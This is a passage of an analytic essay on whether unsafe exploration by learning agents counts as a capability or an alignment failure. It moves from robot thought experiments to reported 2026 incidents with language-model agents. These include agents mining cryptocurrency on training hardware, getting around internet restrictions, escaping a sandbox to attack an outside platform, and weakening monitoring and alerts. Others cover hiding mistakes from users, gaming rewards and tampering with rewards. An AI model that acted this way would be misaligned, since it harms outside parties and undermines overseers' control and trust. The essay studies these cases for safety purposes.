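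The treatment-room accident is a mistake for the same reason the joke is. Nothing in the robot or its training could have shown that the nurse was there.

The swerve is harder to classify. The robot did not know that it was about to turn left, which suggests a mistake. But the random rule is part of the training process, and anyone who knows the rule can calculate the 2.5 percent chance of a left turn, so the reason for the swerve seems intrinsic. The engineers chose the rule, but they probably would not endorse using it beside a patient. If so, the swerve counts as misalignment under the detailed definition, even though the reward was correct and the robot had not learned a wrong goal. The plan's list of two sources would then be incomplete.

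A defender could answer that the training process matters only through what it has built into the system. Shah and colleagues support this reading when they describe what a system knows as all the information it contains, including heuristics built in by training. A random number drawn outside the policy is not such information, so the swerve would be a mistake after all. The fire exit raises the same question, because the penalty is in the engineers' code but has not yet affected the robot. The narrower reading fits the word "know" better, and under it neither accident counts as misalignment.

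Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside for the rest of the plan, which deals only with harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well as it does for human mistakes, because mistakes involve no adversary. Such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they acknowledge that this is partly because so few harms count as severe. Where misuse is plausible, defences against deliberate attackers should also stop accidents.

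They nevertheless name four ways to reduce mistakes. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so one way is to make systems more capable. Developers can also keep systems out of situations with extreme stakes, as the leaders of the United States and China did when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A third way is to use shields, which helped one AI system that cools data centres stay within safe limits. Finally, developers can deploy a system in stages and raise the stakes only as they find and fix problems, as they have done with self-driving cars.

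This list closely matches the methods for making exploration safe. Shields appear in both, and an agent that gradually enlarges its set of safe policies is carrying out its own staged deployment. Classifying unsafe exploration as a mistake is therefore a good guide to its remedies.

The case for giving mistakes a low priority is weaker when the agent is exploring. Safety engineering works for human mistakes partly because most workers avoid actions whose results they can't predict, but an exploring agent may seek out such actions. Shah and colleagues also identify two settings where a mistake could most plausibly do severe harm: military use and scientific research, in which a system might develop a dangerous technology without realizing that it is dangerous. A system that tries out new compounds or organisms to see what they do is exploring, so some of the worst mistakes that Shah and colleagues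 consider possible would come from exploration.

### Failing by the agent's own standards

Hubinger argued that preventing accidental mistakes is simply a capability problem. His argument concerns models that have goals of their own, and it can be laid out as follows:

1. From the model's perspective, an accident is a failure that the model did not intend or would not endorse afterwards.
2. A model that has an accident in this sense has fallen short of its own goal.
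3. Producing models that do not fall short of their own goals is the problem of producing capable models.
4. Preventing accidents is therefore a capability problem.

He made the claim only to the extent that it could be made about any problem in machine learning. He also thought existing research on safe exploration was useful.

The argument fits the case of the treatment-room door. The robot's goal was to deliver medicine without hurting anyone, and it might have done so if it had known more about how hospitals use their rooms. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, likewise treat capability misgeneralization as a failure of competence, but for simplicity they assume that training ends before deployment begins. Their classification therefore does not cover a robot that injures someone during training or one that never stops learning.

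The second premise fails for the swerve because the random rule overrode the policy. The policy was not incompetent, and making it more competent would not help. Hubinger's argument is about the model's own perspective, and the rule is not part of the model, so the argument would not cover the swerve even if someone called the whole system of policy and rule incompetent. He would probably agree, since he counts imposed random moves as across-episode exploration and considers improving such exploration a safety problem.

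The laundry passage is a problem for the first premise, which doesn't make clear whether the porter's injury was an accident. If it was, an agent can have an accident without lacking skill.

The third premise is sound, but it is reassuring only if the model's goals are right. Ngo and colleagues explain why with a policy that plans using two learned models. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in each state. A better transition model would probably make the policy more competent, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the policy will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

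At the fire exit, the robot's reward model predicts no penalty for blocking the exit. Suppose the robot decides to park there. With a poor transition model, it ends up where it intended 60 percent of the time, and with a good one 99 percent. The expected penalty on the first attempt is

poor transition model: 0.60 × 500 = 300 points

good transition model: 0.99 × 500 = 495 points.

The robot does more harm because it has become better at driving. To avoid the harm, it needs to know more about what the engineers want.

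### More skilful experiments

A more capable agent can also carry out longer and more deliberate experiments, the kind that Amodei and colleagues feared more than random moves. Suppose there is an open lift shaft at the end of an unused corridor, and reaching it takes ten correct moves in a row. A robot that picks each of its ten moves at random from four options gets there with a probability of

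(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in a million.

A robot that decides to find out where the corridor leads gets there nearly every time.

Hubinger gave a related reason to worry more about learned exploration than about random moves. He argued that if a policy is safe without exploration, adding random moves is safe on average as long as the environment is safe on average, and that engineers know how to check an environment. They can, for example, put a railing round the stairs. But when one learned policy does both the exploring and the ordinary work, they can no longer assume that the policy is safe apart from its exploration.

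Skill can also make experiments safer. An agent that understands its surroundings may see that it can learn about the corridor from a floor plan. Shah argued that designers need to restrain exploration only if they doubt the agent can properly calculate the value of information, which is how much better it would do if it knew the result. They could also supply the information another way, such as through human input, and remove exploration altogether.

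An agent that calculated correctly would weigh the chance of an open shaft against the benefit of a shortcut, and would often stay away. The danger comes from agents that are much better at carrying out an experiment than at judging its risks. These abilities may not improve together, especially if the agent earns rewards for successful deliveries far more often than it encounters a serious hazard.

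### Learning whether the goal is right

Hubinger distinguishes capability exploration, which teaches an agent how to reach its present goal, from objective exploration, which teaches it whether that goal is the right one. His most important objection to relying on capability is that an agent with a goal will naturally do the first, because knowing more about its surroundings helps it get what it wants, but has no similar reason to do the second.

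Hubinger's example is an agent in a maze. The designers want it to reach the end, but it has learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze, the arrow and the end are in different places. Exploring helps the agent find its way around the larger maze, so it gets better at reaching the arrow. But it will not try both the arrow and the end to see which one its designers meant. He considers this the most worrying combination, because the agent's skill carries over to the larger maze while its goal remains wrong.

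Shah replied that an agent would explore its objective if it were uncertain about it, and that it should do so in the same way as it explores anything else, according to the value of information. Suppose the agent has 100 runs left and can ask its designers which place is right. If p is the probability it gives to the arrow, then asking is worth

100 − 100 × max(p, 1 − p) runs.

At p = 1 this is zero, so an agent that is certain about its goal never asks, however capable it is. At p = 0.9 it is 10, so the agent should ask unless getting the answer means giving up more than 10 successful runs.

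The reply shows that objective exploration needs no special mechanism beyond uncertainty about the goal. But Shah assumed a well-specified distribution over possible objectives, and said that without one there is no proper way to explore them. Hubinger answered that it was far from obvious how to choose the distribution, how to produce an agent that acts on it, or how to verify that this had worked. An agent that considers only the arrow and the entrance as possible goals could ask which was right and never learn about the end of the maze. Greater capability would help it calculate with its distribution but would not add the true goal to it.

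A robot with the right goal doesn't have the maze agent's problem. The fire exit case comes closest, because the robot has to find out how the engineers value one outcome. If it is uncertain, it has a reason to ask, but it might also have a reason to block the exit and see whether anybody complains. Blocking the exit would be objective exploration, and it would also be harmful. Hubinger therefore asked whether designers should restrain objective exploration as well.

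### Irreversible harm by an agent that accepts correction

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist being shut down or having its goals changed. A 2015 paper from MIRI, a research institute, also required that such an agent create no new agents that resist correction. The essay *Simplifying Corrigibility* instead classifies creating an uncorrectable AI as a failure of safe exploration, along with starting a nuclear war, releasing a deadly virus, and removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. All of these would be disasters, but an agent could cause any of them without resisting correction.

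The essay proposes dealing with them through the agent's utility function, its ranking of outcomes. Designers could rank an outcome higher if it resembles the initial state and would be easy to reverse. Accepting correction is different, the essay argues, because a ranking of final outcomes cannot straightforwardly capture it. Researchers could therefore work on the two problems separately. In the comments, the author also counted manipulating the programmers as a failure of safe exploration, because the effects would be drastic and permanent. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The author replied that the tools for making AI systems take low-impact, reversible actions do not yet exist.

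On this account, unsafe exploration comes close to being an alignment failure, because the remedy is to change what the agent wants. However, the essay uses the term unusually widely. It includes an agent that starts a nuclear war to achieve some goal, even though that agent is not gathering experience. The essay's author originally knew of no AI safety researcher working on the problem and later added a mention of one talk. Amodei and colleagues had called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, so they evidently meant something different by it.

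The proposal would still help with some harmful experiments. A robot that strongly preferred outcomes it could undo would be more reluctant to push an unfamiliar door. But it would have to know which outcomes it could undo, and Wei Dai has argued that this depends on what one values. He was replying to Shah, who expected a well-motivated system to realize easily that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood human values better. Dai observed that nobody can literally reverse all the consequences of an action, so "reversible" has to mean that one can reverse the effect on what matters. An agent with little idea of what matters might have to treat almost any action as irreversible.

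A hospital robot that moves a patient's chart and puts it back an hour later has restored the room to its original state. If a doctor needed the chart during that hour, the robot has not undone the harm. To avoid that harm, it would have to know what charts are for, which is the kind of knowledge it was supposed to gain by exploring.

### Whether greater capability reduces the harm

An agent with a correct reward and a correct goal can do harm because it moves at random, doesn't know what an action will do, doesn't know about a penalty, or takes a gamble whose odds it knows. Capability affects each of these causes differently.

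Whether greater capability makes exploration safer depends on what improves. A better policy doesn't prevent random moves, and at the cliff, better estimates brought the agent closer to the edge. A better learning algorithm does reduce the risk, because the agent needs fewer trials. If the robot can stop exploring after 10 passes by the staircase instead of 100, the chance of at least one fall drops from 92 percent to about 22 percent. Designers can get a similar benefit by reducing the randomness near hazards, which requires foresight but not a more skilled robot.

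Greater capability helps most when the agent does not know what an action will do. Suppose the robot learns to listen at doors and can tell with 95 percent accuracy whether somebody is behind one. The initial chance is one in five. If the robot hears nobody, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.013.

Pushing the door then carries an expected injury penalty of 13 points and saves at most 3, so a robot that calculates correctly leaves it shut. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance of hitting someone falls to about 1 in 4,000 and the expected penalty to a quarter of a point, so pushing can be worthwhile. The more accurate robot will eventually injure somebody, whereas the less accurate one would have injured nobody if it had accounted for its own error rate. Better prediction lets the robot weigh the risk instead of pushing blindly, which is an improvement if the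 penalty is right, but it does not bring the harm down to zero.

If an agent hasn't yet learned a penalty, it helps to be able to learn from fewer incidents or from other sources. An agent that generalizes well needs only one fall off the cliff, instead of one from each of 11 cells, and an agent with a reliable memory won't forget what it learned. An agent that can read could learn about fire exits from the sign on the door. This is the best argument for treating unsafe exploration as a capability problem, because a system that already knows a lot about people has much less to learn by hurting them. But it has to apply that knowledge to its own decisions, and in the fire-exit example better driving alone increased the harm.

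For gambles with known odds, greater capability can make an agent accept larger risks. In the earlier example, an agent with 100 steps left could risk a 10 percent chance of breaking down, at a further loss of L, to double its safe income of 1 point a step. The gamble was worth taking if L was below 800. Suppose a more skilful agent reduces the chance of failure to 1 percent. It should then take the gamble if

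0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × L > 100,

or if L is below 9,800. An agent ten times as reliable should therefore accept a possible loss about twelve times as large. If the stakes stay the same, people are safer with the more skilful agent. If it takes on riskier work because it is more reliable, the expected harm from a gamble at the limit actually rises slightly, from 80 points to 98.

Making an agent more capable is therefore a good remedy for some kinds of ignorance, but it may not help with unknown penalties, and it is the wrong remedy for random moves imposed on the agent. When a gamble is justified, people must decide whether to reduce the harm from it based on how much risk they will accept, and a more skilful agent cannot decide that for them. It is reasonable to call unsafe exploration a capability failure if that means the agent's motives were not at fault, but misleading if it means the harm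 will disappear as agents improve.

| Holder | Test | Verdict on unsafe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Is the agent trying to do what its operator wants? | An error by an aligned agent, if the agent is capable enough to have motives |
| Shah and colleagues | Did the system know that it would cause harm its developers did not intend? | Usually a mistake, caused by a lack of capability or information; imposed random moves are unclear |
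| Hubinger | Did the model fail by its own standards? | Accidental mistakes are a capability problem; improving across-episode exploration is a safety problem |
| Ngo and colleagues | Outside its training conditions, is the policy incompetent, or does it competently pursue the wrong goal? | Capability misgeneralization if a deployed policy acts incompetently; harm during training is not covered |
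| Amodei and colleagues | Is the objective correct, and would the system behave well with perfect beliefs? | A separate safety problem that arises despite a correct objective |
| *Simplifying Corrigibility* | Is the harm irreversible, or does the agent resist correction? | Separate from corrigibility; designers should address it through the agent's preferences |

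## Language-model agents that act on real systems while they are trained

Some language models trained to carry out tasks on computers have affected real systems during training. These cases are harder to classify than the cliff or hospital examples, because the developers have published only part of the evidence and a flawed reward often explains the behaviour at least as well as exploration does. A training run that OpenAI stopped in September 2026 comes closest to unsafe exploration under a correct reward, because the company says its reward already penalized what the agent did.

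### How a language model explores

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same task therefore usually differ, even without added random moves.

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a typical training loop. The model acts by writing tokens, such as a computer command, and receives an observation, such as an error message. This repeats for many turns, and the whole attempt then gets a single number as its reward. The algorithm uses a batch of scored attempts to update the model, which then makes the next attempts.

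A common way to use the scores is to compare several attempts at the same task. For n attempts with rewards r₁ to r_n,

advantage of attempt i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r_n)/n.

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program and earns 1 point for each attempt after which the program passes its tests. If three attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375.

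In this simple version, the advantage applies to everything the model did in the attempt, including steps that didn't help solve the task. Suppose that in one of the three successful attempts, the model also searched through another user's private files. The algorithm makes that search more likely too. If the engineers subtract a point for it, the attempt's reward drops to 0, the average to 0.25 and the advantage to −0.25, so the algorithm makes the search less likely. But it can do so only after the model has searched the files, just as the robot learned about the fire exit only by blocking it.

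With enough attempts, sampling produces even rare behaviour. Alibaba trained ROME on more than a million trajectories, which are records of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting harmfully in each attempt, we should expect ten harmful actions in a million attempts. Corrections can also come late because many attempts run at once. Alibaba's software can run tens of thousands of environments simultaneously. If 20,000 attempts are under way and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action before the algorithm has learned from any of them is about 86 percent.

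Language models also explore within an attempt. To repair an unfamiliar program, a model may list the files, read the error messages and change one line to see what breaks. These experiments are harder to separate from across-episode exploration than they were for the robot with an epsilon-greedy rule, because the same random draws produce both the experiments and the variety the algorithm learns from.

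### Why a reset may not be enough

If a model only writes text, a failed attempt at a maths problem does no harm, and the developers can delete it. A model with tools can run code, change files and send requests to other computers. Developers usually confine it to a sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out the model's actions. Alibaba's system gives each task its own sandbox, so an agent that damages its files doesn't disrupt other tasks. It also restricts each sandbox's network access.

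Developers can discard a sandbox after each episode and start a new one. This provides the reset that much of learning theory assumes, but it restores only what was inside the sandbox. If the agent has uploaded a private file or changed a public website, a new sandbox does not undo that.

Researchers documented activity going back to mid-May 2026 by OpenAI's agents on a public German-language coding wiki, where the agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. In its statement on the incident, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI did not say whether it was training the agents at the time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the edits were unsafe exploration.

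### ROME and the mining of cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and other computer work. While Alibaba's team was collecting its attempts at tasks, the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources.

The team first suspected an outside attacker or a misconfigured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, and their timestamps matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started these actions itself. In one case, it opened an unauthorized remote connection to an outside computer. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs and exposed the company to legal risk.

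ROME is a poor example of harm under a correct reward. The harm occurred during training, but the reward probably did not cover it. ROME's programming tasks came with tests that checked whether the code worked, and such tests do not penalize an agent for mining on the side. The team added security training only afterwards, which also suggests that the original scoring ignored the problem.

However, the agent's mining suggests exploration, in which sampling turned up a rare and useless action. A gap in the reward does not explain it. The boat circled the lagoon because circling earned points, but mining and the remote connection were neither part of the agent's tasks nor needed to complete them. An agent with the same reward and full knowledge of its surroundings would presumably not have used the processors to mine.

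Alibaba's team prefers another explanation and calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that the actions served some further purpose, but the team does not explain what mining could have been for. Training might also have reinforced mining by accident, if it occurred in attempts that passed their tests. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how the attempts with violations scored and whether violations became more common during training.

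The team's account of the incidents describes what the agent did but not how it reasoned, so it also doesn't show whether the agent knew it lacked permission. Opening a remote connection takes several coordinated steps, so it was hardly a slip like the robot's random turn. But an agent can carry out a plan competently without any information about whether it has permission.

In response, the team built tasks with hidden security hazards, along with example solutions that avoided them, and used both in later training. The examples serve much the same purpose as a mentor's demonstrations, but the team learned what to demonstrate only from the first violations.

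### A run that OpenAI stopped

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a model on a search task in which it had to find information about the author of a blog post, using clues from the post and some biographical details. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length, describes what happened when the search tool returned unrelated results.

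The agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored web pages and searched it for the answer. When this failed, it looked for a way to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

One of the agent's first questions to the chatbot was about the capital of France. A capable language model already knows the answer, so the question was useful only for testing whether the connection worked, which makes it an unusually clear example of within-episode exploration. The agent then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked about further ways to use the web. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news report on the incident, adds that the agent still failed the task and admitted that it could not reliably identify the person.

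This happened while OpenAI was training the model, and OpenAI wrote that the "existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". The agent was evidently aware of the restriction to some extent, because it looked for another route after the system blocked its direct request to the chatbot. But it may not have understood that this route was forbidden. OpenAI still classifies the behaviour as misalignment, because its definition includes getting around restrictions.

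If OpenAI is right about the reward, the incident meets most of the conditions for a counterexample to the two-way split, because the agent acted to gather information, the feedback was correct and the developer calls the result misalignment. The case is weak for the remaining condition, that the agent was not competently pursuing some other goal that fitted its earlier experience. Earlier search tasks probably rewarded agents that kept trying until they found the answer. That experience would fit "find the answer" as well as "find the answer by permitted means". An agent that had learned the first goal would look for leaked answers and then for a way out of the sandbox, as this one did. The question about France served the same goal. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a strong rival explanation.

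The reward may also have been less reliable than OpenAI's sentence suggests. Suppose that leaving the sandbox raises the chance of solving a task from 20 to 50 percent, that a solution earns 1 point, and that a violation costs 1 point if the grader detects it. With a detection rate of q, leaving the sandbox changes the expected reward by

0.5 − 0.2 − q = 0.3 − q.

If the grader detects fewer than 30 percent of violations, training favours violations on average, even if the grader penalizes every one it detects. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's later review found earlier attempts to reach the network, some of which its security systems had not properly detected. The grader may work separately from those systems, so this does not prove that the grader missed the same attempts. But we cannot conclude from the penalty for one violation that the feedback was correct throughout training.

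The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert 12 minutes after the agent received an outside reply, and a human reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until OpenAI stopped it manually. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

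The known damage was slight because the agent sent only a handful of questions to a public service. If it had deleted somebody's data instead, the penalty and the alert would both have come too late. OpenAI has since added automatic blocks at two independent layers. These are the kind of shield that would have kept the Q-learning agent from falling off the cliff.

### An attack during an evaluation

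In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack did far more damage to an outside organization than the September incident, but it is a weaker example of unsafe exploration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as an escape from a sandbox during an evaluation, a test of what a model can do. An evaluation does not normally update the model, so even if the agents were experimenting, they were not being trained on the results.

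Accounts of the incident differ on this point. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* places the events "during training". The software developer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's timeline begins on 7 May with a new training run for an experimental model, and he suspects this is the key to what went wrong.

Both descriptions could be partly right if the agents learned the behaviour in training and repeated it in the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use the board about a month earlier. If such attempts had earned good scores in training, the algorithm would have made them more common, and the agents in July would have been repeating a rewarded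 habit. The fault would then lie mainly with the reward. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists reward hacking as a common problem in both training and evaluations.

*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also weakened an internal monitoring system during ordinary work on two coding tasks, and that the company could not yet satisfactorily explain why.

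### Cases that a flawed reward explains better

In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward intended for honesty by adding unnecessary disclaimers. The first such disclaimer may well have come from exploration, and it did no harm, but the reward made adding them a habit. Anthropic removed the habit by returning to an earlier copy of the model and changing the training environments.

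OpenAI found more worrying behaviour while training its GPT-5.6 models. Several instances put instructions in their task summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. This is some evidence of awareness, since a model can hardly give instructions to hide a mistake without representing it as something to hide. If graders relied on the model's reports, concealment would have raised its score, which would mean the reward was misspecified. The article does not say how these attempts scored.

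In another incident, an unreleased OpenAI model was asked to name large lakes and found the right answer by running code. It then had to cite a web source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to use as the citation. The model did not need to upload anything to learn about lakes, and the demand for a citation explains the upload much better than exploration does. It is unclear whether OpenAI was training the model at the time.

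Anthropic tested whether flawed rewards can produce more serious misbehaviour. It trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated to earn rewards or could have, then placed it in simulated situations modelled partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

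The experiment is good evidence that a flawed reward can cause this kind of behaviour, but it does not show that a flawed reward caused any particular incident. Another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the faulty environments. Ordinary training had such faults too, however. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating.

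Tasks that a model cannot solve without cheating are especially harmful. If seven of eight attempts fail honestly and one earns a point by cheating, the average is 0.125 and the cheat has an advantage of 0.875 over that average. An honest solution to the fair task had an advantage of only 0.625 when three of eight attempts succeeded, so training reinforces cheating on the impossible task more strongly.

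Exploration still plays a part in these cases, because better rewards would not prevent a model's first attempt at cheating. That attempt alone could do harm if the model has access to real systems.

### How developers responded

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause followed incidents in evaluations, not harm during training. Before resuming most of the training, Anthropic installed a classifier to monitor these environments, which it designed to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

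OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

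A safety case, like the theorems about mentors and safe starting policies, depends on its assumptions. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run it stopped on 20 September. It relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The agent reached the internet before the engineers knew it could, and the monitoring detected it.

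By November, OpenAI had concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of isolation and says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break through them. If the isolation holds, the agent can explore recklessly without hurting anyone outside. But as with Barrington's simulators, the agent will face some situations for the first time after its release.

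### Learning from live users

Developers cannot keep a model isolated if they want it to learn from the people who use it. Alibaba built ROME into iFlow CLI, a program that gives users an agent for their own work and is designed to support continuous refinement from their feedback. *Let It Flow* describes a training cycle in which newly updated weights periodically replace the ones the agent is using. The algorithm discards an attempt if the model has been updated too many times since the attempt began. A discarded attempt in a sandbox wastes only computing time, but if a developer ran the same cycle on live users, the attempt could already have changed somebody's files.

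Live feedback can be wrong even when users give it honestly. Suppose a coding assistant earns a point whenever a programmer accepts its suggestion. A programmer accepts a command that tidies up her project, and a week later she discovers that it also deleted her only backup. By then the assistant has received its point, and the algorithm has made the suggestion more likely. This is misspecification, although exploration produced the first suggestion. If she had noticed the loss at once and rejected the command, the feedback would have been correct, but the backup would still be gone.

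The less often developers update the model, the more people the same mistake can affect. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 requests an hour and a new version makes a destructive suggestion in one request out of 50,000, which is two incidents an hour. If the feedback is correct and a single update removes the behaviour, updating every two hours limits the damage to about four incidents, while updating daily allows 48.

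Frequent updates, however, leave less time to test each version, and every update can introduce a new mistake or make the model forget something it had learned. Developers can instead collect feedback from a fixed version, train the next one offline and test it before release. They can also give the new version to 1 percent of users first. With daily updates, the 48 incidents would then fall to about one every two days, but developers would also have far fewer reports to help them notice a problem.
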